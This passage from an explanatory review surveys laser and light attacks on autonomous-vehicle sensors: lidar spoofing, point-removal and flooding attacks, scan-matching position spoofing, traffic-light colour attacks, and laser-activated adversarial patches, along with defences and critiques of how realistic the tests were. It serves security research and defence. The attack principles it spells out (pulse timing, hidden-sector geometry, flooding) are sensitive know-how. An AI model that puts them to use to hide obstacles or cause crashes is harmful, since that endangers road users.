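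CARLO missed between 92% and 100% of the successful frustum attacks, depending on the detector. The researchers had placed the false points behind a real car, which blocks the lidar's pulses. Few pulses could pass through the false obstacle, so CARLO found little empty space in it. SVF missed 90% of the attacks. CARLO also failed against ordinary injection at 30 metres, a distance that Sun's group had not tested.

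CARLO created a new weakness. It rejects a detected car as fake if many points lie behind it, so an attacker can get a real car rejected by adding points there. In simulation, adding up to 200 points worked on more than 40% of cars 50 metres away.

The physical part of the study was much smaller. A laser placed clusters of points behind a target car and moved them nearer and farther. The target car moved in some runs, but the laser and the lidar under attack never did. Hallyburton and colleagues acknowledge that the victim would have to be moving for the attack to cause serious harm, and that nobody had fully demonstrated the aiming this requires.

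The researchers again used recordings and software to test the effects on tracking. In an intersection scene, they injected ten clusters over two seconds, placed so that a car seemed to accelerate towards the victim. The tracker accepted eight of them and predicted a collision in just over a second. In a motorway scene, five clusters over one second made the car ahead appear to pull away while it was keeping its distance. A cruise control that relied on this track would speed up and close the gap.

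They also tested Apollo in the LGSVL driving simulator with false points in front of the target car, and it made an emergency stop. The test was not fully closed-loop, because the researchers recorded a normal simulated drive, altered the sensor data, ran Apollo on the altered data and then replayed its commands in the simulator. They had wanted to put the false points behind the target car, where the attack is stronger, but Apollo could barely perform evasive manoeuvres even when they sent a car straight at it.

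### False positions

A driverless car also uses lidar to work out where it is. It compares each new point cloud with a stored map or with earlier scans and looks for the movement that makes them line up best. Engineers call this scan matching, and in its simplest form the car solves

minimise, over T, the sum of e(T·p)² for all points p

where T is the car's assumed position and orientation, and e is the distance between a point, placed according to T, and the nearest matching surface. How well this works depends on the surroundings. In a long tunnel with smooth walls, the walls fix the car's sideways position precisely, but the points line up almost equally well if the car is a few metres farther along.

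Small position errors matter because a car needs to drift only 0.29 metres on a local road, or 0.74 metres on a motorway, to touch the lane line, according to *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025). But scan matching is hard to disturb, because it uses thousands of points from all directions and can tolerate many bad ones. When earlier researchers injected random points, they mostly shifted the estimated height, which hardly affects steering.

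Nagata and colleagues looked for places where a car depends on only a few surfaces to estimate its position. They calculated the direction in which the match was weakest and scored each point by how much it constrained the position estimate in that direction. In a street lined with buildings, the important points lay all around the car, so enough of them remained when a spoofer altered one sector. In open areas they were often close together, and a spoofer able to alter an 80-degree sector might affect almost all of them.

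The team first tested the score by simulating 16 spoofer positions, with ten runs for each. They then attacked the lidar of a real moving vehicle, and the position errors reached at least 4.2 metres, more than the width of a typical lane, with all three localisation programs they examined. In this scenario, the attacker knows the route in advance, as with a driverless bus, and the vehicle finds its position from lidar alone, without satellite positioning or inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. Many cars combine lidar with these sensors, so the result applies to a simpler system than most driverless cars would use.

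A follow-up, *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026), dropped both restrictions. The attack also worked in places with plenty of structure, and two of the three programs combined lidar with inertial sensors. The earlier attack injected a curved wall at a fixed distance, and much of its effect on the position estimate cancelled out because different parts of the curve pulled the estimate in different directions. The new attack uses a flat wall or a corner, which pulls more consistently, and moves it towards and away from the lidar. The wall has to move far enough between scans to distort the match, but if it moves too far, the software discards it as an outlier.

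The researchers simulated the attack on recordings from a university campus, with the spoofer at 100 locations along each of three routes. They counted an error of 3 metres or more as a success. Attacks with the fixed wall succeeded 22.8% of the time on average, and those with the moving wall 87.2%.

The physical test took place indoors, with a VLP-16 and an inertial sensor on a rig resembling a small mobile robot. Nagata and colleagues report a success rate of nearly 100% with all three programs, based on running each program 100 times on the same recorded data with different random settings. This shows that the result was repeatable in software. It is weaker evidence of how often a fresh attack would work, and no evidence of how an attack would affect a car at road speed.

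Their defence, ISD-SLAM, keeps a separate estimate of the car's movement from inertial sensors or wheel rotation, which laser light cannot affect. It compares this estimate with the movement that scan matching reports:

D = w₁ × difference in direction + w₂ × difference in speed

If D exceeds a threshold, the software discards the lidar position and uses only the inertial estimate. Once the attack ends, it restarts scan matching and joins the new path to the old one. ISD-SLAM keeps the lidar and inertial estimates separate so that it can detect when they disagree. Two of the programs that the attack defeated also used an inertial sensor, but they blended its readings with the lidar's, so the false points still influenced the result.

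In simulation, 96% of the defence's alarms were correct, and it caught 97% of the spoofing errors. The researchers chose the weights and the threshold on one route and tested them on others, but they say it is still difficult to find the best weights for an unknown route. They did not try the defence in the physical experiment. Inertial estimates also drift as small errors add up with every metre travelled, so the car can rely on them only for a short time. For the attack to work, the spoofer must know the lidar's scan pattern, and Nagata and colleagues expect the attack to be less effective against newer models that use timing randomisation or pulse fingerprinting.

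## Laser pulses that hide real obstacles from lidar

Hiding a real car takes less precision than faking one, because the real car's points only have to end up somewhere else, while a fake has to resemble a car closely enough for a detector to accept it. Shin's group had hidden a metal plate by saturating a lidar with continuous light, but only for a few seconds. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2023) found a steadier method in *You Can't See Me*, which exploits the fact that spinning lidars commonly ignore anything very close.

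The sensor, the program that reads its data and the driving system may each discard points nearer than a set minimum, because lidars measure very short distances poorly and the car's own roof can reflect their pulses. For the VLP-16, the researchers found a built-in minimum of 40 centimetres, which Apollo raises to 90.

To hide an object, the attacker sends a false echo that seems to come from inside this minimum distance. The false echo is brighter than the real one, so a lidar that keeps only the strongest return records the false point instead of the real one. A filter then deletes the false point because it is too close, leaving the point cloud empty in that direction. The method also worked when the VLP-16 recorded two returns per pulse. The researchers think their pulses were so strong that the lidar registered nothing else.

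The false pulse has to arrive within 2.7 nanoseconds of the lidar firing, the time light takes to travel 40 centimetres and back. To do this, the attacker must predict the lidar's pulses, as in the injection attacks on the same sensor. But they don't need to design a pattern or study the neural network, because the detector never receives the points it would need to recognise the obstacle.

### From a traffic cone to a simulated collision

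Cao and colleagues began indoors with a traffic cone. At 2 metres the VLP-16 normally recorded about 120 points on it, and clearing a sector 6 degrees wide removed them all. The equipment could reliably clear up to 45 degrees. How much a sector hides depends on the distance:

hidden width = 2 × d × sin(θ/2)

Here θ is the angle of the sector and d is the distance from the lidar to the object. A 5-degree sector hides a strip 1.7 metres wide at 20 metres, about the width of a car, but only 0.4 metres wide at 5 metres. A hidden object can therefore reappear as the car gets closer.

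In an outdoor test, the researchers mounted the lidar on a stationary vehicle, and a pedestrian crossed 4 metres in front of it. While she was in the cleared sector, for about 17 seconds, her points disappeared, along with the object that Autoware had built from them. The attack was weaker in daylight and at greater distances, which they tested up to 10 metres.

They then simulated the attack on KITTI recordings of 100 pedestrians and 100 cars. Removing every lidar point took a sector of 8 degrees for the pedestrians and 24 degrees for the cars, but the detectors failed with narrower sectors. Apollo's confidence fell below its threshold at 3 degrees for pedestrians and 15 degrees for cars.

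Adding a camera did not help much, even though the camera images still showed every pedestrian. When the attack cleared a 4-degree sector of the lidar data, three camera-lidar systems that had detected between 63% and 80% of the pedestrians each detected 4%. Autoware's fusion accepts an object only if the camera's box and the lidar's box overlap by at least half, so it rejects any object without a lidar box. Requiring both sensors to agree protects against phantoms, but it lets an attacker hide an object by attacking only one of them.

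For the effect on driving, the researchers ran Apollo in the LGSVL simulator. The car accelerated towards a pedestrian or a stopped car at a crosswalk, up to 32 km/h. Without an attack it stopped more than 10 metres short. With a 5-degree sector cleared it could hit the obstacle, even when the obstacle was hidden for only 40% of the drive. If the obstacle reappears at distance d, the car can still stop only if

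d > v²/(2a)

where v is its speed and a its deceleration. (The paper prints the inequality the wrong way round.) At 32 km/h and a firm 6 metres per second squared, the car needs about 6.6 metres, plus whatever it covers before the brakes act. The simulation assumed that every point in the sector disappeared, which was not always true in the physical tests.

In the moving test, a person drove a car carrying the lidar towards a traffic cone at about 5 km/h, starting 5 metres away, so each approach lasted less than four seconds. The attack removed at least 90% of the cone's points 92.7% of the time, and all of them 83.6% of the time. The researchers blame the misses on imprecise aiming.

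This attack is easy to notice because it leaves an empty wedge in the point cloud. Cao and colleagues wrote a check that raises an alarm if a scan has a gap wider than one degree. It caught all 611 of their recorded attack scans, with no false alarms in 75 normal ones, and took about 8 milliseconds per scan. CARLO, the defence that Sun's group had designed to reject sparse fakes, made the attack slightly more effective. When a few points of a real car survived the attack, CARLO could classify them as a fake and delete the car.

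### Nine lidars, old and new

Nearly all of this work relied on one lidar, the VLP-16, which dates from 2016. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) compared nine lidars, three from the VLP-16's generation and six newer ones.

On the VLP-16, the researchers' improved equipment injected more than 6,000 points across over 80 degrees, well beyond earlier results and enough to draw a complete car or write words in the point cloud. Defences against sparse fakes, such as CARLO, therefore have little to detect on this sensor. But of the seven lidars for which the researchers report injection results, only the VLP-16 let them choose the shape. Another old model, the VLP-32c, fires two lasers at once, so each false pulse moved two points together. The newer models all had timing randomisation or pulse fingerprinting.

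Timing randomisation makes the lidar fire at slightly irregular moments. The lidar calculates distance from the actual firing time, so its own measurements stay correct, but an attacker who expected the pulse at a different moment places false points at the wrong distance. For example, if the lidar fires 100 nanoseconds later than expected, the false point lands 15 metres from where the attacker wanted it. The error changes with each pulse, so the points of a fake car scatter into a cloud. Sato and colleagues measured the irregularity of five lidars and converted it into distance, finding standard deviations from 1.5 metres for the RoboSense Helios to 110 metres for the Leddar Pixell. Even 1.5 metres is too much for the removal attack of Cao's group, which has to place its points within the first 40 to 90 centimetres.

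Pulse fingerprinting helps a lidar recognise its own pulses. The Hesai XT32 sends two pulses for each measurement and, as far as the researchers could tell without official documentation, varies the time between them. It accepts an echo only if the gap matches, so it usually rejects pulses from other sources. Both features were designed to stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with each other, and their protection against attackers is a side effect.

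Randomisation protects a car from injected objects better with some detectors than with others. In simulations with the measured irregularities, five detectors trained on KITTI accepted between 16% and 34% of the fake cars on average, down from 80% to 100% without randomisation. But PointPillars accepted 90% when trained on a dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft, and 100% when trained on nuScenes, another public driving dataset. Both versions could recognise a car from as few as ten points, which made them easy to fool with fake cars but harder to blind to real ones than the detectors that resisted fakes.

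### Interference without synchronisation

Randomisation stops an attacker from predicting the lidar's pulses, so Sato and colleagues built a removal attack that does not need to predict them. It fires pulses at the lidar so rapidly that at least one arrives whenever the lidar is listening for an echo, however irregularly the lidar fires. This pulse is stronger than the true echo, so the lidar records it instead, at a random distance. The points that should show a car scatter along their lines of sight, in front of the car and behind it, and no longer form its shape. The attack is black-box and does not depend on the lidar's scan pattern.

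In an outdoor test, the flood of laser pulses hid five real cars from the PointPillars detector in Apollo in every one of 100 consecutive frames, a little over ten seconds of data.

The table compares the two kinds of removal on seven lidars. The percentages are the share of points removed within the sector the laser affected.

| Lidar | Protection | Synchronised removal | Unsynchronised removal |
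|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | none | 96.9% | 78.1% |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | none | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| Livox Horizon | timing randomisation | not possible | 79.9% |
| Intel L515 | timing randomisation | not possible | 91.3% |
| RoboSense Helios | timing randomisation | not possible | 24.8% |
| Ouster OS1-32 | timing randomisation | not possible | 43.8%, in a sector under 1° wide |
| Hesai XT32 | pulse fingerprinting | not possible | 2.1% |

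Two of the low figures are weak evidence about randomisation. The Ouster uses an unusual wavelength, and the team had no laser to match it. The laser covered only part of the Helios's very tall field of view; near the middle, where cars and people appear, removal was about as complete as on other lidars. The XT32's low figure does reflect its protection. Only about 100 points disappeared, when foreign pulses happened to have the right gap between them.

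The team then applied these removal rates in a simulator, with Apollo driving at 40 km/h towards a stationary car. They ran ten trials for each lidar and each distance at which the attack began. When the attack began 18 metres or more from the car, Apollo crashed every time with the VLP-16, the VLP-32c and the Helios. When it began at 10 metres, Apollo crashed once in 30 trials with those lidars. Apollo did not crash with the XT32 at any distance.

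The attack's success against the detector was a poor guide to whether the car would crash. Randomisation lowered that success by 35% on average, yet the car crashed about as often with the Helios as with the unprotected VLP-16. Against the XT32, the attack fooled Apollo's detector 32% of the time, but the car always stopped. The researchers think tracking made up for the missed detections.

### At 60 km/h

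None of these lidars had been on a fast-moving car. In 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, listed eight earlier studies with physical attacks. Five had used only stationary lidars. The other three had tried moving ones:

| Test | Speed of the lidar | Greatest range |
|---|---|---|
| Early tracking prototype from Cao's group | 0.4 km/h | 4 m |
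| Traffic-cone test from Cao's group | 5 km/h | 10 m |
| Jin and colleagues, attacker moving alongside | no speed relative to the attacker | 15 m |
| Sato and colleagues | 60 km/h | 110 m |

Their own test took place on a private road. A person drove a car with a lidar on its roof past a pedestrian, who stood 2 metres to the side of the lane for safety. The attack equipment stood at the roadside, 10 metres from the pedestrian, and fired at the lidar from about 110 metres away. The team made four runs at each of six speeds and recorded how often a detector missed the pedestrian once the car was within 70 metres of her.

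The researchers attacked two newer lidars, the Livox Horizon, which randomises its timing, and the Hesai AT128, which fingerprints its pulses. The next table gives the share of frames in which the detector missed the pedestrian at 60 km/h. The figures without an attack come from the paper's detection rates, which are not broken down by speed.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, attack | Horizon, no attack | AT128, attack | AT128, no attack |
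|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

In the Horizon test, the detector found the pedestrian between 20 and 40 metres away in every frame without the attack and in almost none with it. The researchers chose 20 metres as their benchmark because it is the braking distance at 60 km/h, which leaves out reaction time. If the software takes half a second to respond, the car covers another 8 metres before braking, so it must detect the pedestrian at least 28 metres away to stop in time. Higher speeds did not weaken the attack, which worked somewhat better at 50 and 60 km/h than at lower speeds when the car was close.

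The AT128 result is harder to interpret. Beyond 50 metres, the attack hid a pedestrian whom the detector always found without it. At 20 to 30 metres, the detector missed her about half the time with or without the attack, so the 50% figure is not evidence that the laser had any effect. Sato and colleagues attribute the attack's lower success rate at close range mainly to scans in which their equipment failed to register the lidar's light, but the detector's poor performance makes it hard to tell how much those failures mattered.

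The AT128 needed a different attack, because the plain flood had removed at most about 20% of its points. The new attack uses partial knowledge of how the lidar scans to concentrate pulses on the moments when the lidar faces the object. More pulses then compete with each true echo, and more of them match the lidar's mark by chance. In the laboratory, this removed all of the AT128's points and 96% of the XT32's within a window 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high. Outdoors, it hid a real car 12 metres from the XT32 in 98% of frames over 15 seconds. The XT32 was the lidar that had prevented every simulated crash in the previous study.

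Because the attack concentrates its pulses, it works well only over a small area, which is enough to hide one pedestrian or one car but not a whole street. When the researchers widened the window to 60 degrees, removal on the XT32 fell to 38%.

The team also tested injection at 60 km/h, using the older VLP-32c because this attack depends on the lidar firing predictably. They placed a false wall ahead of the car, and the wall contained about 1,000 points when it was 20 to 30 metres away. An injected wall needs to last only a few frames to cause hard braking, while a removal attack has to keep working until the car can no longer stop in time.

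### A crash at walking pace

For the final test, Sato and colleagues had Autoware.ai, an older version of Autoware, drive a small development vehicle with a VLP-32c towards an inflatable model of an SUV. Without the attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short. With the flood of pulses switched on, it failed to detect the model and drove into it. In a second test, the vehicle, travelling at 15 km/h, stopped in front of a false wall and stayed there for as long as the attack continued.

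According to the researchers, this was the first lidar spoofing attack on a vehicle under the control of driving software. In this closed-loop test, the lost points led to a collision. But the vehicle travelled at no more than 5 km/h, to avoid damaging the test site, and the lidar was an old model without randomisation or fingerprinting. Autoware.ai found objects by grouping nearby points into clusters, without a neural network.

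The car in the fast test had a human driver, and the car that crashed was moving slowly. Sato and colleagues think a crash at speed is "very likely to be feasible", because the attack hid the pedestrian for long enough at 60 km/h. That inference is reasonable for a car that relies on one lidar, but weaker for a car with several lidars, cameras and radar, since its other sensors might detect the obstacle.

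The researchers do not expect extra sensors to solve the problem. Several lidars on one car usually cover different areas, they argue, so hiding an object may require an attack on only one of them. Cao's results with camera-lidar fusion also suggest that a working camera is not enough if the software requires lidar confirmation. If the software braked for an object reported by either sensor, real objects would be harder to hide, but the car would also brake more often for objects that aren't there. Results from an open-source system don't establish how a commercial operator's cars would react. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that robotaxis such as Waymo's may have their own countermeasures. Before publishing, they informed companies that use lidar in highly automated cars.

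The road also made the attack easier. It was straight and flat, and the team knew the lidar's height in advance, so the equipment had to track the lidar only from side to side. On a hill or a rough surface, the lidar would also move up and down. The researchers argue that cars seldom go fast on such roads, but this is less convincing for a motorway over hills. The equipment was specialised and, by their account, costly. An attacker who wants to stop one car has cheaper options, but the researchers point out that someone might choose this one to damage the reputation of self-driving cars.

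### Stronger marks and recovered echoes

Pulse fingerprinting held up best until the attackers adapted to it, so an obvious response is to make the mark more complex, for instance with four pulses instead of two. The difficulty is eye safety, which limits how much laser power a lidar may emit in a given time. Sato and colleagues set out the trade-off in their study of nine lidars. If a lidar divides the same power among N pulses, each pulse gets 1/N of it, and

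range ≈ original range / √N

A lidar that reaches 200 metres with one pulse would reach about 141 metres with two and 100 metres with four. Giving every pulse full power would keep the range but multiply the light that could enter a bystander's eye. The researchers suggest looking for marks that are hard to imitate with few pulses, or using a wavelength such as 1,550 nanometres, which the eye tolerates better. They tested no lidar of that kind. Timing randomisation has neither drawback, so they recommend it for every new lidar, although it does not stop the flood.

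The flood should at least be easy to detect, because ordinary scenes rarely produce such random scatter. Cao's check for empty wedges would probably miss it, since the sector still contains points. Sato and colleagues suggest measuring how disordered the points are and slowing the car when the disorder is too great. This would protect the people around the car, although the car still could not locate them.

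During a flood, the true distances to the hidden objects are missing from the point cloud. In *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) tried two standard outlier filters, which deleted some of the noise but restored none of those distances. The team, which includes several of the people behind the attacks, then examined the signal from which the lidar builds the point cloud. For each measurement, a lidar records how the incoming light rises and falls over time, then picks out a peak and discards the rest. The true echo is usually still in that recording during a flood, hidden among stronger pulses.

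To separate the attacker's pulses from true echoes, the researchers use the fact that many modern lidars measure in several directions at once. The attacker's beam is wider than the sensor, so its pulses appear at the same moments in the recordings from every direction. True echoes arrive at different times because they come from objects at different distances. Subtracting the average of the recordings recovered less than half of the points in simulated attacks. A neural network trained to mark the attacker's pulses recovered more than 82%.

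They then tested it against a real flood, using a lidar they had developed with a manufacturer to output the full recordings. A detector found almost no vehicles in the attacked data. After reconstruction, the detector found 92% of the hidden vehicles when the lidar was stationary and 73% when it was driven at up to 30.5 km/h. The team had trained the network only on simulated attacks. It ran at about 32 frames a second on a high-end graphics card, which is fast enough for a car. However, it needs data that ordinary lidars discard, and the team tested it only against the plain flood, not the concentrated version that defeated fingerprinting.

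## Laser and pulsed light aimed at cameras

Blinding a camera, as Petit's group did in 2015, is a crude attack because a car that receives a white picture can detect the problem and slow down. An attacker gains more from a picture that looks usable but that the software misinterprets. Researchers have since produced such pictures by laying a coloured beam across the scene, tinting a traffic light, using a laser to activate a printed patch, and flashing a lamp at cameras that merge several exposures. The tests range widely in realism, from a phone photographing a banana to a moving car 80 metres from the laser.

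### A coloured beam across the picture

Duan, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Laser Beam*, treated a laser beam as a straight coloured line drawn over a photograph. Five numbers describe the line, and the attacked picture is a simple sum:

attacked picture = original picture + beam (colour, angle, position, width, brightness)

Any pixel value above the maximum is set to the maximum. The attacker controls only five numbers, which leaves very little freedom compared with a digital adversarial example, where every pixel can be changed separately. However, this restriction lets a person with a laser pointer roughly reproduce the result.

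The researchers searched for a line that minimised the classifier's confidence in the correct label. The search changes the line by a small random step, keeps the change if the confidence drops, and stops when the label changes. It often gets stuck at a line that no small step improves, so they restarted it from other random lines. It succeeded on 72.8% of images with a single start and on 95.1% with 200 restarts. The attack is black-box, but it needs the classifier's confidence scores, and it queried the classifier for them an average of 834 times per image. An attacker can't get these scores from a passing car, so they would have to search in advance on a similar network.

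These figures come from 1,000 photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The classifier ResNet50 had labelled all 1,000 correctly before the attack, and any wrong label counted as a success. A yellow beam across a king snake made the network label it corn, whose texture is a little like the snake's scales. In other cases the network seemed to label the beam itself. With yellow and orange beams, "candle" was among the five most likely labels for 6.2% of pictures, up from 0.2%.

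Indoors, the team shone laser pointers at a banana, a conch shell and a stop sign against a black background and photographed them with a phone. The attack worked on all three, so the reported 100% success rate is based on three objects. Outdoors, it succeeded 77.43% of the time against a stop sign. The paper doesn't give the distance to the sign or the number of trials.

The tests did not involve a car, and ResNet50 assigns a single label to a whole image, unlike the object detectors that cars use. Duan and colleagues say the method is weak in moving scenes and see it mainly as a threat in poor light, when a beam is more visible.

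In *Blinded by the Beam*, Solanki, Amiri and colleagues (2026) used a fixed laser pattern instead of searching for a new beam for every picture. They found that it still reduced the accuracy of object recognition and disturbed the fusion of camera and lidar data. Duan's results had already suggested that this might work, because one fixed simulated beam produced wrong labels on 58.9% of images. The beam may not have caused all of those errors, since ResNet50 mislabels about 22% of ImageNet images without a beam.

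This success was measured in the models' output. Solanki and colleagues also built a detector for the attack. It uses simple filters and colour checks to catch obvious laser marks, and shape analysis to look for subtler ones. It reached more than 90% accuracy in real time on a compact computer. But accuracy combines missed attacks and false alarms, and a car needs an extremely low false-alarm rate. At 30 frames a second, a rate of just 1% would interrupt the car about every three seconds.

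Speed is another constraint. *Laser Guard*, a similar detector, takes about 24 milliseconds to detect a laser spot and 57 to detect a beam. A camera running at 30 frames a second captures a frame every 33 milliseconds, so a single detector at this speed could not check every frame for beams.

Duan and colleagues trained the classifier on pictures with random beams. This lowered the attack's success rate from 95.1% to 77.2% and roughly tripled the number of requests it needed. Unlike many such defences, the training did not make the classifier worse at reading ordinary pictures, but the attack still succeeded often enough to be a serious problem.

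### Red lights that look green

Any wrong label was a success for Duan's attack, whereas *Rolling Colors* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack meant to make a red traffic light read as green or a green one as red. Two of the researchers had also run the 2016 camera tests in which a laser damaged a sensor.

A brief laser flash aimed at the lens of a rolling-shutter camera leaves a stripe of the laser's colour in the image. If the stripe falls over a traffic light, it can change the light's apparent colour. Köhler's group had earlier used similar stripes to hide objects from detection software.

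The brightness has to be right. Each pixel sits behind a red, green or blue filter, but the filters are imperfect and let through a little of the other colours. Yan and colleagues model the effect on each colour as

new value = min(old value + laser strength × filter response, 255)

where 255 is the highest value a pixel can have. Suppose the green pixels register 60% of a green laser's light and the red and blue ones 10%, roughly as on one sensor whose data they cite. A laser strength of 300, in arbitrary units, adds 180 to green and 30 to each of the others, which tints the picture green. A strength of 2,550 pushes all three colours to the maximum, and the stripe turns white. The laser therefore has to outshine the lamp without saturating the sensor.

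The attack also requires the software to still find the traffic light. Apollo, like many systems, first locates the light and then classifies its colour, and a badly placed stripe can make it miss the light. Missing the light is safer than misreading its colour, because a car whose map shows a traffic light at the junction can stop when it doesn't see one. The researchers counted these cases separately.

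The researchers tested five stationary cameras on a rooftop, with Apollo and a second open-source program written for a recognition contest. The traffic light stood 5 to 15 metres from the camera and had lamps half the normal diameter, so it appeared the same size as a normal one at 10 to 30 metres. The table shows the results for the camera sensor they believe Tesla used, which was the most vulnerable of the five. The last column gives the remaining cases, in which the software read the light correctly, as yellow, or as off.

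| Software | Attack | Intended misreading | Light not found | Other result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | red to green | 31.7% | 21.7% | 46.7% |
| Apollo | green to red | 73.3% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| Contest program | red to green | 28.3% | 12.5% | 59.2% |
| Contest program | green to red | 99.2% | 0.8% | 0% |

Averaged over the two programs, red-to-green attacks on this camera succeeded 30% of the time and green-to-red attacks 86.25%. Across all five cameras, the averages were about 21% and 54%. (The paper's text gives 44.95% for the second figure, which does not match its own table.)

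Making Apollo read a green light as red is much easier than the reverse. Apollo failed to detect the traffic light equally often in both directions, so on this camera the difference arises when Apollo classifies the colour. In an earlier test on a single traffic light, Yan and colleagues varied the laser's power. The red laser made Apollo read green as red across a continuous range of power, while the green laser worked only at scattered values. An attacker using the red laser could therefore get the power somewhat wrong and still succeed.

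They do not explain why the software behaves this way. Mixing the colours can't be the whole reason, because red and green light make yellow whichever comes first. Their simulation results also conflict. On 498 traffic lights in recorded street scenes, using the best settings for each light, the green-to-red attack again did better, at 34.4% against 18.2%. But when they tried many combinations of settings on sample images, more worked for the green laser (22.6%) than for the red one (9.6%).

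Yan and colleagues first tested the attack on the road with the laser inside the car, which avoided the problem of aiming. They drove at 5 to 20 km/h with a traffic light 30 metres ahead. Apollo misread the light over a run of consecutive frames in 23 of 27 trials, sometimes for more than a second. They then moved the laser to the roadside, 40 to 80 metres from a car travelling at up to 20 km/h, and one of them aimed it by hand. The beam stayed on the camera in 77 of 88 trials. Red-to-green attacks succeeded in 16 of 38 trials (42.1%) and green-to-red attacks in 9 of 50 (18%), reversing the earlier order.

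The researchers blame unsteady aiming for the lower overall rate but don't comment on the reversal. With so few trials, better aim during the red-light runs might explain it. The 86.25% rooftop rate is a poor estimate of what would happen on a street, and the rooftop results are no reason to think the more dangerous error is rarer.

A person drove the car in these tests. To study driving decisions, the team changed the colour of a virtual traffic light in the LGSVL simulator to match their best results. Apollo started to brake or move off within half a second of the change. In some runs it drove through a red light and hit other traffic, or stopped in the middle of the junction. These runs show what a successful attack could cause, but little about how often it would succeed.

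An attacker outside the car can't see where the stripe falls in the picture, so the stripe may miss the traffic light or drift across it for only a few seconds, although half a second could be enough. Yan and colleagues propose making the camera expose its rows in random order, which would scatter the stripe over the whole image. This made the attack ineffective in simulation, but carmakers would need image sensors that support it.

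### A printed patch activated by a laser

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that makes a neural network misread a camera image. It affects every passing car, so someone is likely to notice the errors and remove it. *L-HAWK* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a patch that has little effect until a laser adds a coloured stripe to the camera image of one chosen car. Depending on the patch's design, the patch and stripe together can hide a stop sign, create a false one or make the network mistake one object for another.

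An earlier attack, TPatch, used sound waves to disturb the camera's image stabiliser, but the attacker had to be within 7 metres of the car. A laser works from much farther away. The laser attack is white-box, meaning the attacker must know the internals of the neural network, and it also requires a camera of the same model as the target's.

The team had to make the patch harmful with the stripe and harmless without it. In simplified form, they solved

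minimise, over patch and stripe, a × (error with the stripe) + b × (error without it)

Here "error" means how far the network's output is from what the attacker wants, and a and b set the balance between the two goals. Other terms keep the patch printable and fairly natural-looking. The program improves the patch, then the stripe, and repeats this many times.

It also has to predict what a real stripe looks like. Laser light scatters inside the lens and leaves irregular speckles that change with the angle of the beam. *Rolling Colors* had simulated them with a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, which turned out to be a poor match. Liu and colleagues recorded them instead:

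stripe with speckles = average of frames with the laser − average of frames without it

They repeated this under different conditions and trained the patches on the results. The table shows the attack success rate at each stage, starting with TPatch's method, which optimises only the patch.

| Intended error | Patch only | Patch and stripe | Patch and stripe, with recorded speckles |
|---|---|---|---|
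| Hide an object | 10.7% | 36.9% | 97.6% |
| Create an object | 0.5% | 25.1% | 95.5% |
| Change an object's label and box | 14.4% | 42.8% | 99.6% |
| Change the label of a whole picture | 35.1% | 62.3% | 85.0% |
| Average | 15.2% | 41.8% | 94.4% |

The rise from 41.8% to 94.4% therefore came from modelling the stripe realistically. All of these tests were digital, with the patches and stripes pasted into images. They show that a patch works much better when trained on realistic speckles, but they don't measure how well it works on a street.

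For the stationary tests, the researchers parked a car with four cameras 30 metres from the laser. They recorded about 300 frames in each test and counted only the best 150 consecutive frames. They reported average success rates of 99.8% for hiding objects, 88.4% for creating them and 90.3% for changing them. But these averages include recordings without the laser, in which "success" meant that the patch had no effect. With the laser on, the averages were 99.6%, 79.0% and 84.4%.

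The laser stood 50 metres from the car in the moving tests, and a person drove the car towards the patch at 5 km/h. The paper's abstract reports a success rate of 91.9% at this distance. That figure covers only hiding and creating objects, and only the best 50 frames in a row, less than two seconds of video. Longer sequences show how much this choice matters:

| Intended error | Best 50 frames | Best 150 frames |
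|---|---|---|
| Hide an object | 100% | 98.0% |
| Create an object | 83.3% | 44.4% |
| Change an object's label and box | 68.7% | 34.4% |

Another test used speeds from 10 to 50 km/h and counted every usable frame. As speed rose, the success rate fell from 100% to 84% for hiding, from 85.3% to 52% for creating, and from 69.3% to 32% for changing. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to difficulty keeping the laser on the camera. Each result at 50 km/h is based on 25 frames.

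The 50 metres is the distance from the laser to the car. In the moving tests, the patch was never more than 15 metres from the car. When the researchers tried to create a false stop sign with the car parked, the attack had almost no effect beyond 12 metres because the 60-centimetre-wide patch looked too small in the picture. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 16 metres to stop under firm braking of 6 metres per second squared, not counting its reaction time. Hiding a stop sign for only the last 15 metres would therefore be too late if the car had already seen the sign and begun to brake. A false sign that appears at that distance could still cause sudden braking, and a larger patch should work from farther away.

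These tests didn't use a self-driving car either. The closest substitute was a small robot programmed to stop at stop signs, and the attacks succeeded against it more than 80% of the time. An attacker who doesn't know the network would also do worse. In digital tests, patches trained on one family of image classifiers fooled classifiers of a different design 44% of the time on average.

One defence the team tried, training a detector on attacked images, reduced the attack's success rate from 94.4% to 41.6% but also lowered the detector's score for ordinary detection from 45.4 to 34.5. Three programs that search pictures for adversarial patches found the patch at least 99% of the time with the laser on, but less than 5% of the time with it off. An inspection of the roadside before an attack would therefore probably miss the patch. The researchers also consider these programs too slow for a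 moving car.

### Flashes that upset merged exposures

Domeke and colleagues used an ordinary flashing lamp instead of a laser, and did not need to know anything about the neural network. Their attack, called FLASH, targets HDR cameras that merge a short exposure with a longer one. The light that the lamp adds to each exposure is

added light = lamp brightness at the camera × time the lamp is on during that exposure

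One sensor design combines several exposures into each image, the longest lasting about 50 milliseconds and the shortest 0.8 milliseconds. Flashes are likely to hit the long exposure but may miss the short one, so the two can record different lighting. The camera then has to merge exposures that don't match, and the result depends on software that manufacturers usually keep secret.

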